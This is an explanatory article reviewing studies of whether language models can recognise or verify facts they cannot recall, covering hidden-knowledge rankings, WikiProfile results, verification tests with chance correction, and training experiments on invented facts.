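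Gekhman and colleagues call the first three scores external, because they use only the model's output probabilities, and they call the classifier's score internal. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score by a statistically significant margin. *RankAlign* (2025) also scores many candidates by generation and by verification, but it correlates the two scores, which measures whether they agree, not whether either is right.

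### The Volvo B58

*Inside-Out* works through the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" in detail. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine of the same name. The model Gemma 2 9B gave these scores.

| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | Per token | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
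| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Ranked by probability, "Volvo" comes above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so the correct answer ranks higher in three pairs and K is 3/8. Correcting for length lowers K to 2/8, because the longer answer "BMW Group" is less probable than "Volvo" as a whole but has a slightly higher probability per token.

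P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, and the definition counts a tie as zero. If a tie counted as half a win, as is usual in similar statistics, K would be 0.69. The same scores would look poor in a plain true/false test, because the model accepts both Volvo and BMW as true.

The classifier scores the correct answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs, although "Volvo" is only narrowly ahead of "BMW Group". It also gives every candidate less than 0.5, so a tester who used it to label answers true or false would reject all six. The low scores don't reduce K, which depends only on the order of the candidates.

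The example illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is weak evidence of knowledge because the question contains the word "Volvo". A rule that preferred candidates containing that word would also reach a K of 1. Evidence for hidden knowledge must come from the results over many questions.

### What the experiment found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions covered four relations: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because each question has one clear correct answer but many possible answers. Capitals are easier to guess because there are only about 200.

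For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more according to its probabilities. In 64% of questions, the model had not produced the reference answer in the same form, so they added it. A second model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled every candidate right or wrong. They dropped about 8% of questions because all the sampled answers were correct, which left no wrong answers to rank them against.

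P(True) gave a higher K than either kind of answer probability for all three models on all four relations. So recognition did better than recall on the same candidates, even when both scores came from a single model's outputs. This advantage may not hold everywhere. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two kinds of score on ARC science questions using the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability. The model's verdict on its answer had a lower error than the answer's total probability for Phi-2 (0.210 against 0.228) but a higher one for Qwen-7B (0.253 against 0.204). The Brier score penalises unrealistic probabilities as well as bad rankings, so a model could do badly on it and still have a good K.

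The classifier had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These leads are relative, so a 40% lead would mean, for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50.

For 56% of questions, every sampled answer was wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong candidate.

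Gekhman and colleagues also made a stricter count, which includes a question only if no sample gave a correct answer in any wording, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and K* was 1. This reduced the share of questions from 9% to 7.2%. The probability limit must have removed very few questions, if any, because an answer with a 1% chance per attempt would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 cases. The drop probably comes from the ban on other wordings. That ban excludes the Volvo question, since Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" but did produce "Volvo". On the strict count, the classifier ranked the candidates perfectly in about one in eight of the questions where all the samples were wrong.

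### Picking the best of 1,000 answers

A model that ranks answers better than it produces them should be able to improve its results by sampling many answers and returning the highest-scoring one. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the same samples. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
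| Most common of the 1,000 | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Highest classifier score | 23.7% |
| Highest classifier score, with the reference answer added to the list | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.3% |

Using a thousand samples and a trained classifier gained only 2.5 percentage points over the greedy answer. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best of the external scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain required access to hidden states.

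The accuracy of any such method is the product of two shares:

accuracy = C × s

C, which researchers call coverage, is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate on the list, and s is the share of those questions on which the method picks a correct one. Here C was 44.3% and the classifier's s was about 53%, and their product is the 23.7% accuracy. Since s cannot exceed 1, accuracy cannot exceed C. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proves this limit for every method that only selects among existing answers. A better recogniser can raise s, but it cannot get a question right when none of the candidates is correct.

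Drawing more samples is a slow way to find unlikely answers. An answer with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, 1,000 samples will include the answer 63% of the time, but if p is one in 100,000, they will include it only 1% of the time. On the author questions, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added answers with a combined probability of only 0.003. Voting is more limited still, because it returns the most common answer and fails whenever that answer is wrong, even if the samples also include correct ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this to explain why coverage can keep rising with more samples while the accuracy of voting levels off.

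Adding the reference answer removes the limit, because every list then contains a correct candidate. Accuracy rose to 32.0%, which is the basis for the claim that the model fails to generate many answers it could recognise. The experiment is only diagnostic, because adding the correct answer requires already having it. The classifier still ranked a wrong answer first in 68% of questions, so most of the failures on these obscure facts persisted even when the model only had to recognise the answer.

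Gemma, which had the largest relative gap in K, benefited least. Choosing answers with the classifier raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer raised it to 27.6%, compared with 34.5% for Llama. K rises when a correct answer moves from fiftieth place to tenth, but a user would still get a wrong answer. A large gap in K is therefore a poor estimate of how many more questions a model could answer.

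### Does a good ranking show knowledge?

The result depends heavily on which wrong answers are on the list, as it does in multiple choice. If the list for the Volvo question had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have reached a K of 1. Sampling the candidates from the model fills the list with errors the model is likely to make, so the test is harder than it would be with random company names.

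But this method puts answer probability at a disadvantage. Wrong answers are on the list because they are probable under the model, while the reference answer is included even if its probability is almost zero. "Volvo Buses" comes last of six here, though it might well rank above thousands of companies that Gemma would never name. So part of the difference between answer probability and the other scores comes from how the list was made. P(True) may also be at a slight disadvantage, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. Each model also has its own list, so the gaps of 14% and 57% come from different tests.

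The classifier may have outperformed P(True) because it learned the task in training, rather than by revealing information already in the model. *Not One Belief* (2026) also warns of this danger. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against it by keeping the facts in the training questions separate from those in the test. They also trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that the classifier had to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. The classifier did nearly as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000.

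However, the right answers in the training data were all greedy answers that matched the reference exactly, and the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes improbable text more common. A classifier could learn from this that tidy, database-style names are right and odd strings are wrong. That would favour the reference answer whenever the researchers added it to a list. A preference for probable answers can't explain the 9%, though, because those answers had almost no probability.

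Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that the form of an answer can be a strong cue to whether it is correct. They had small Qwen3 models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then predicted which conclusions were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten surface features such as length and completeness predicted this better than its hidden states did, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818. AUC is the same kind of measure as K, but pooled over questions. The models often failed by writing fragments, which made errors easy to spot. The form of a spouse's or record label's name is a much weaker cue, and K compares only answers to the same question, so surface features should have a smaller effect in *Inside-Out*. A classifier trained on surface features alone would measure that effect, but *Inside-Out* compares its classifier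 only with the three external scores.

Villuri and colleagues' second objection is that most supposedly hidden knowledge shows up in the scores a model gives its possible answers. They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "YES" every time. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.887. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, with an AUC of 0.989 for the classifier and 0.980 for the score difference.

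This doesn't explain the 40%, because K doesn't depend on thresholds and *Inside-Out* had already compared the classifier with P(True), an output score of the same kind. It does show that the classifier's lead can be tiny on another task. In that task, the models drew conclusions from premises in the prompt, and the results could differ for stored facts.

P(True) might also do better with a better prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used a single prompt without examples, while their classifier was trained on thousands of labelled answers. Adding solved examples would probably not close the gap, as they mainly improved P(True)'s calibration in the 2022 experiments. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one helped much more. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the experiment tested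 only three. A better prompt could shrink the 40% gap it found, and a better classifier could widen it.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether hidden states reflect truth at all. It argues that they mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something stored, and that false answers based on strong associations arise in nearly the same way as true ones. "BMW" for the B58 looks like this type of error, yet the classifier ranked it below both correct answers. One example can't settle the question, but the lead in all 12 combinations is hard to explain if hidden states contain no information about which answer is right.

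Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether this kind of information is specific to a particular model. They trained classifiers on hidden states to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own, largely because the models succeeded and failed together on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where they differed, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Adding Qwen-3-32B did not change the trends. So hidden states seem to carry some information about what a particular model has stored, but the advantage is modest, and the classifiers were not given any candidate answers.

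Labeling errors affect K* most, since one wrong label can turn a perfect ranking into a failed one or the reverse. K can also change a lot when the list is short. In the example, if the grader had marked "Volvo" wrong because the exact maker is Volvo Buses, K would have fallen from 0.375 to 0 for answer probability and risen from 0.625 to 0.8 for P(True).

Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of the grader's decisions by hand. On questions about manufacturers, its weakest relation, about 91% of the answers it accepted were correct. They found no mistakes among the rejected answers they checked, but for the spouse relation they checked only 135 of 311,324. Finding no errors in a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or over 6,000 overlooked correct answers, when the grader had found only about 3,400. The real number is probably far smaller, because most of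 the rejected answers were the names of other people. Still, an overlooked correct answer could make it seem that a model never produced a fact when it had.

### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters because the method requires a thousand answers per question, a label for each, and several scores. The closest evidence on larger models comes from other measures. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in their data but still fail to recall many of them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 are better at verifying less widely covered facts than at generating them. Neither result shows how a larger model would rank hundreds of its own wrong answers.

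Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, came closer to the original design. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from the same source, again covering four relations, and 1,000 from another set. They drew up to 100 answers to each question with reasoning switched on or off. Coverage, the C of the formula above, was higher with reasoning for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly twice as high for Qwen3-32B. The weaker models gained the most. The experiment doesn't replicate the results for K, because it measures which answers a model can produce and not how it ranks them. It does suggest a limit to the finding about answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts. *Inside-Out* prompted the models to return just the answer, and a model that reasons first might produce some of those answers.

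## How large the gap is

The most detailed figures for large models come from WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Calderon and colleagues used it to test 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Each fact has ten tasks: two passages that lead up to the answer, four open questions, and a multiple-choice version of each open question. Each model did every task eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, which produced about 4.5 million replies.

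One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Both passages come from the start of the band's Wikipedia article and leave out Paterson's name. Two of the open questions ask for the bassist and two ask for the band.

Each multiple-choice question has three wrong options, some of which are easy to rule out. The question about the band lists Friends Again as an option, even though the question itself mentions the three former members of Friends Again. In the question about the bassist, two of the wrong options are men who had played in Friends Again, so knowing that band's line-up is enough to exclude them.

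### Choosing the facts

Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that were probably in models' training data but hard to guess. They took the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini-2.5-Pro pick out names, dates and other details that the preceding text pointed to without revealing. This produced 33,709 candidates, which further checks by the same model cut to 12,031. From these, they drew 5,000, balanced by topic and type of answer. They later discarded more than half of the 5,000, mostly because the model classified a pair of questions as trivial or badly matched, or because a web search found a second possible answer. They then manually checked the 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty.

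This selection limits how far the results generalise. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they assemble training data, so a high rate of encoding on its opening paragraphs is weak evidence about obscure facts elsewhere. The hand check also helps the strongest models, because it removed faulty questions only where those models had failed, but removing 43 facts can't raise a score by more than about 2 points. Few faulty questions seem to remain, since the researchers found 3 errors among 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong.

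### Encoded facts and known facts

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two passage tasks, and as known if it passes all four open questions. The table gives results for models that answered without reasoning first. The last two columns are calculated from the detailed results.

| Model | Encoded | Known | Encoded but not known | Share of encoded facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
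| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 40.2% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 35.5% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 33.7% | 65% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 25.9% | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode nearly all the facts in the set, but GPT-5 fails to recall about a third of them and Gemini-3-Pro about a quarter. Calderon and colleagues give this range as 25–33% in one place and 26–34% in another. The detailed results round to 26% and 34%, and their August 2026 summary gives only those figures. If the models reason first, the failures fall to 11–12%. A newer model isn't always better, since GPT-5.2 encodes and knows fewer of these facts than GPT-5.

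The passage tasks seem to miss few of the facts that a model knows. If they missed many, models would often fail both passages about a fact but pass all four open questions. This happened for at most about 0.5% of facts, even in Gemma 3 27B, which failed both passages for 23% of facts. Models may also pass some passage tasks by guessing, which is harder to rule out. The passages are typically about 100 words long, and that much text about a band narrows down who its bassist could be. Testing models on passages about events after their training ended would show how often they can pass using the context alone.

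Among Google's four open Gemma 3 models, the larger ones store more facts and also recall a much larger share of what they store. Recall rises from 6% of encoded facts at one billion parameters to 47% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that greater size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access. The share of facts that a model encodes but doesn't know does rise, from 13% in the smallest model to 40% in the two largest, but the smallest model encodes so few facts that it can't fail to recall many.

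The related claim that the main source of errors changes with model size is well supported. The 1B model fails mostly on facts it hasn't encoded. For the 27B model, facts it encodes but can't recall outnumber those it hasn't encoded by 40% to 23%.

### Popular and rare facts

The researchers also compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro, again without reasoning.

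| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Known, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded and known, as a share of all facts | 84% | 60% |

Calderon and colleagues argue from figures like these that leading models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Gemini-3-Pro fails on about 24 more facts in every hundred from the least visited pages, and it encodes roughly 19 of those 24.

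Popularity also strongly affects whether a fact is encoded, though the effect looks small in a model that encodes nearly everything. Gemini-3-Pro fails to encode 5.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 0.5% of those from popular ones, so a rare fact is 11 times as likely to be missing. Once encoded, a rare fact is only 2.4 times as likely to go unrecalled (36.7% against 15.4%). In the three smallest Gemma models, which are far from encoding everything, the difference between rare and popular facts is not much larger for recall than for encoding.

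The "rare" facts in this comparison are also only relatively rare. Every fact comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article, and page views are only a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in training text. Zhong and colleagues used scientific papers with at most two citations, which are probably much rarer.

### How much of the gap comes from the pass rules

None of these figures measures the recall-recognition gap directly, because the passage tasks test cued recall and the percentages for encoded and known facts exclude the multiple-choice tasks. The scores need no correction for chance, since blind guessing almost never produces an answer such as "Bobby Paterson".

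The rules for passing are a bigger complication, because passing either of two tasks is easier than passing all four. Suppose a model passes every task for 90% of facts, with or without a passage, and that its results on the different tasks are independent. Then

encoded = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The rules alone would produce a 33-point gap, about as large as GPT-5's, in a model that did equally well on all six tasks.

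In practice, a model's results on different tasks about the same fact are correlated, because it tends to pass them all if it has stored the fact firmly and fail them all if the fact was absent from its training data. This correlation reduces the effect of the rules. Suppose the model always passes on 80% of facts and has an even chance on each task for the other 20%. It still passes each task 90% of the time, but now it encodes 95% of the facts and knows 81%, a gap of 14 points. If it instead passed all six tasks for 90% of facts and failed all six for the rest, both figures would be 90%.

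Among the facts it encodes, GPT-5 passes both questions in the article's direction (from band to bassist) 82.9% of the time and both reversed questions 74% of the time. It would pass all four questions on 61% of encoded facts if results in the two directions were independent, and on 74% if they were as closely linked as possible. The actual figure is 65%, much closer to the figure for independence, so the strict rule of requiring a pass on all four questions has a large effect.

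The passage tasks test facts only in the article's direction, so a fairer comparison leaves out the reversed questions. GPT-5 encodes 95.3% of the facts, and for 79% of all facts it encodes the fact and also passes both wordings of the question in that direction. The gap is then 16 points, about half of the original 34. This comparison still requires GPT-5 to pass both wordings but only one of the passages. Given these figures, GPT-5 could average at most 91% of the encoded facts on a single wording, so the gap for one question in the article's direction is between 8 and 16 points.

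For nearly four-fifths of the encoded facts that GPT-5 doesn't "know", it passes both wordings in one direction and fails only in the other, so describing all these facts as ones it can't recall would be misleading. The failures on reversed questions are still real, since a user who asks one may get a wrong answer.

The gap also depends on the pass mark. Calderon and colleagues tried marks up to 0.99, at which a model passes only if every gradable reply is correct. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, so a lenient pass mark doesn't explain their high scores. However, recall failures became more common, which widened the gap.

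### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues measured recognition itself, with verification questions. They wanted to know how the gap changes with the amount of text about a fact in a model's training data. Google and OpenAI don't publish that data, so the researchers used a natural experiment, choosing facts whose coverage differs in predictable ways. The press reports the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of US shares, every trading day. Scores from the NBA, the main US basketball league, get less coverage, and hardly anyone writes about old winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery. For all three topics, the web has more material about recent years than about earlier ones.

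For each year from 2002 to 2024, the researchers sampled 100 closing values, 50 basketball games and 40 lottery draws, or 4,370 facts in total. Each model answered an open question about each fact and judged two statements, one true and one false. The false statements were near misses that changed a closing value by no more than 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20. They tested three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, set to a low level of reasoning.

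The results followed a similar pattern in all three topics. For the facts with the least coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage, verification improved before free recall did, and with the most coverage the models did both well. Closing values reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it in any year. The comparison between topics is less convincing than the one between years, because the topics also differ in how much a model has to produce, such as one number for a closing value and six for a lottery draw.

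Basketball scores from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT 5.4 produced the right score for 50% of games, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, which is 34 points above its free recall. But that comparison doesn't yet allow for guessing. For true/false questions, the chance-corrected share of facts that a model knows is

p = (true statements accepted) + (false statements rejected) − 1

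This holds whether the model's guesses lean towards "true" or "false". For GPT 5.4, p is 0.80 + 0.88 − 1, or 68%, so the gap falls from 34 points to 18. If the errors in the three rates are independent, the corrected gap could be from about 8 to 28 points, given the margins of error that Davidson and colleagues report.

Davidson and colleagues define their own correction, which subtracts 50 points from balanced accuracy when half the statements are true. This would give 34% for the 2013 scores, and a perfect model would get 50%. The correction is fair for comparing verification between models, but the result can't be compared with free recall, which runs from 0 to 100%. That comparison would make GPT 5.4 seem to recognise fewer scores than it can produce. Davidson and colleagues don't apply the correction when they report the size of the gap.

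The correction makes even more difference to the averages over all three topics.

| Model | Free recall | Balanced accuracy | After chance correction | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% | 28 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% | 33 | −4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% | 20 | 2 |
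| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% | 31 | −2 |

After the correction, the average gap is close to zero for every model in the table. Davidson and colleagues claim that distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. Their uncorrected figures rise as the models get smaller, but the corrected ones don't. The uncorrected gap grows largely because free recall can fall to zero while balanced accuracy normally stops near 50%, so a model that knew nothing would appear to have a gap of 50 points. The smallest model, GPT 5.4 nano, produced no correct answers and had a balanced accuracy of 39%. That is below the roughly 50% expected from a model that knew nothing, so its verification score isn't a usable measure of knowledge.

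The correction for guessing is less reliable when a model has partial knowledge, because it treats each verdict as either knowledge or a guess. A model that remembers that a game was high-scoring but not the exact score may reject a score that is 10 points off and accept one that is 1 point off. Larger changes to the scores in the false statements would make them easier to reject and widen the gap, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

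Models can also accept or reject a statement for reasons unrelated to the fact. In one lottery question, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in this kind of prompt usually match the dataset they come from, and accepted the numbers. In another, it concluded that such specific numbers were probably made up as a test, and answered "False".

Refusals also lower the free-recall scores. The GPT 5.4 models often declined to produce lottery numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most often on the topics and years where it did worst. None of the six models refused a verification question, so a model that knows a set of numbers but is unsure of them can lose a point in free recall and still gain one in verification.

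More reasoning had little effect on free recall. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4's reasoning from low to medium, it still produced 45% of the answers. The share of true statements it accepted rose from 82% to 90%, while the share of false ones it rejected fell from 64% to 61%. Its corrected verification score rose from 46% to 51%, which widened the gap by about 5 points. Calderon and colleagues found much larger gains in recall from reasoning, but they compared models with reasoning switched on and off.

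### Settling a dispute

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the basketball figures with a dispute between Alice and Bob over the score of a game from 2013. Alice is right, and they ask GPT 5.4 to check each score separately. It accepts a true score 80% of the time and rejects a false one 88% of the time, so it accepts only Alice's score in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of such disputes. It accepts only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%, of them. In the rest, it accepts both scores or neither.

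Multiplying the rates assumes that the two verdicts are independent, although both concern the same game. If GPT 5.4 has stored the score, it will probably judge both claims correctly, and if it hasn't, it may get both wrong. A different calculation, based on the chance correction, assumes that the model knows 68% of the scores and guesses on the other 32%. To match the observed rates, it has to accept 37.5% of the claims it guesses on. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest values that the observed rates allow under any assumption.

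| Outcome | Independent verdicts | Model knows or guesses | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 70.4% | 75.5% | 68–80% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 2.4% | 7.5% | 0–12% |
| Accepts both | 9.6% | 4.5% | 0–12% |
| Accepts neither | 17.6% | 12.5% | 8–20% |

Alice's chances are good under any assumption, but Bob is three times as likely to win if the model either knows the answer or guesses as he is if its verdicts are independent. The researchers asked the model about a true and a false score for every game, so counting the pairs of verdicts would show which assumption holds.

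They compare verification with asking for the score directly, which they call a coin flip because GPT 5.4 is right half the time. This understates the value of free recall, because a wrong answer will seldom match the score Bob proposed. Free recall therefore supports Alice in half of the disputes, rarely supports Bob, and leaves the rest undecided. Verification settles more disputes but probably supports Bob more often.

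### Comparing the measurements

The next table compares these results with those for scientific paper authors. It omits the percentages from *Inside-Out* because they compare rankings of candidate answers, not shares of facts.

| Model | Facts | Recognition or cued recall | Free recall | Gap in points | Chance removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Wikipedia facts (Calderon and colleagues) | 95.3%, cued recall | 61.8% | 34 | Not needed |
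| Gemini-3-Pro | The same Wikipedia facts | 98.1%, cued recall | 72.4% | 26 | Not needed |
| GPT 5.4 | Basketball scores from around 2013 (Davidson and colleagues) | 68%, verification | 50% | 18 | Yes (34 before) |
| GPT 5.4 | Average of share prices, basketball and lottery | 46%, verification | 45% | 1 | Yes (28 before) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same average | 66%, verification | 65% | 1 | Yes (18 before) |
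| GPT-4o | Authors of papers with at most 2 citations (Zhong and colleagues) | 78.9%, multiple choice with random names | 0.9% | 78 | Yes (83 before) |
| GPT-4o | The same papers | 52.8%, multiple choice with real collaborators | 0.9% | 52 | Yes (64 before) |
| GPT-4o | Authors of papers with over 4,096 citations | 94.5%, multiple choice with real collaborators | 64.5% | 30 | Yes (31 before) |

The gaps range from 1 point to 78, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. For the least cited papers, replacing random names with real collaborators shrinks the gap by 26 points, with the same model and facts. The free-recall tests also differ. Calderon and colleagues require four passes for each fact, Davidson and colleagues ask one open question, and Zhong and colleagues give partial credit for a list of names. Subtracting the basketball gap from the Wikipedia gap therefore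 would not show whether GPT-5 is worse at recall than GPT 5.4.

Even with a fixed test, the gap depends on how well the model has learned the facts. It is usually widest when a model has partly learned a topic, because a model that has stored nothing about it fails both tests and one that has learned it thoroughly passes both. In WikiProfile, the gap is 13 points for the smallest Gemma model, 40 for the two largest, and 26 for Gemini-3-Pro. The paper-authorship results follow the same pattern. Against real collaborators, GPT-4o's gap is 52 points for the least cited papers, 71 for those with 129 to 256 citations, and 30 for the most cited.

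This may also explain why some studies find no gap. Davidson and colleagues note that Yuda Song and colleagues found none for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. They suggest that training data covered those facts so well that free recall had become as accurate as verification.

A model's average gap depends on what share of the test's facts are moderately covered. Suppose the corrected gap is 18 points for moderately covered facts and zero for all others. The average gap is then 1.8 points if a tenth of the test's facts are moderately covered, and 14.4 points if four-fifths are.

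## Why a model recognises facts it cannot produce

The results for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers suggest that models can recognise a fact before they can produce it. But these results come from a natural experiment, which can't prove that the amount of training text is the reason. To control that amount, Davidson and colleagues also invented facts and trained open models on them.

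### Learning invented facts

The training data covered 150 made-up facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten wordings, which gave 1,500 training sentences. The models trained only on these statements, not on questions about them.

After each epoch, or pass through the sentences, the researchers tested both abilities. For free recall, they asked "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" For verification, they showed the same question with the answer "Hoibalbali". They asked each model once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "true" got only half the marks. The models reasoned in writing before every answer.

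Davidson and colleagues tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11). In all of them, verification improved before free recall. For a while, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but couldn't name it. The gap usually shrank with more training, and larger models narrowed it faster. The results were published as curves without numbers, so they show which ability improved first in each model but not the exact size of the gap.

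The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini still had a gap between recognition and recall when training ended. Too few updates probably didn't cause it, since the model trained on eight sentences at a time and made about 188 updates per epoch, while Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B trained on 32 at a time and made about 47. The researchers tuned these settings separately for each model, so differences in learning speed between model families are hard to interpret.

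Developers usually track training by the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the training text a lower probability. Here the loss fell steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so the loss did not reveal the gap. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model writes "Hoibalbali" as five tokens and gives each correct token the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Probability of the whole name |
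|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% |

The loss declines smoothly, but the chance of producing the name rises from very small to high. In verification, the name is in the prompt and the model only has to answer "true" or "false". Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that choosing between two replies is easier to learn than producing a sequence in which every step can go wrong.

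Invented names probably make free recall lag further behind recognition than real names do. A model that learns where Oasis first played already knows how to write "Oasis" and "Boardwalk", and only has to learn the connection between them. With an invented name like "Hoibalbali", it has to learn the spelling too.

The verification test may also have been too easy. The false pairs that the researchers describe join an invented name to a real one, as in the question of whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. They chose real diseases because those have known cures. But a model can reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria from what it knows about malaria, and it can accept Hoibalbali for Blue Striped Axzazari because both names are familiar from training. A stricter test would pair Hoibalbali with another of the invented diseases. If models passed that test before they could produce the name, they would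 have learned which drug goes with which disease.

### Forgetting them again

Davidson and colleagues then trained the same models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia, starting at four points between 0 and 12 epochs after a model had learned the invented facts. Free recall of the invented facts collapsed in every model family and at both sizes. Verification fell more gradually and levelled off at a higher score.

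Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because guessing earns about 50% in verification. But guessing doesn't easily explain why verification levelled off at a higher score in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts. The models could probably still recognise some facts they could no longer produce.

During this phase, the loss on the original sentences was more informative. It rose as free recall collapsed and kept rising while verification held steady. This makes sense because the loss measures how well a model can reproduce a text, which is close to what free recall requires.

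If developers feed in training text in date order, older facts will be followed by more of this later training. Davidson and colleagues suggest this could add to the effect of thin coverage on old basketball scores and share prices. The evidence is indirect, because their experiment trained finished models on short, clean sentences, and the original training of a large model may work differently.

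### Fine-tuning on medical questions

Facts a model learned in its original training can also become harder for it to produce. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, which contains four-option questions from medical exams, and then tested their general knowledge. The tests included open trivia questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, graded by exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is identical to a listed answer apart from minor differences such as punctuation.

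| Test | Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Open | 65.03 → 43.95 | 32.96 → 23.27 | 30.57 → 1.04 |
| PopQA | Open | 19.30 → 11.60 | 5.51 → 4.95 | 2.97 → 1.45 |
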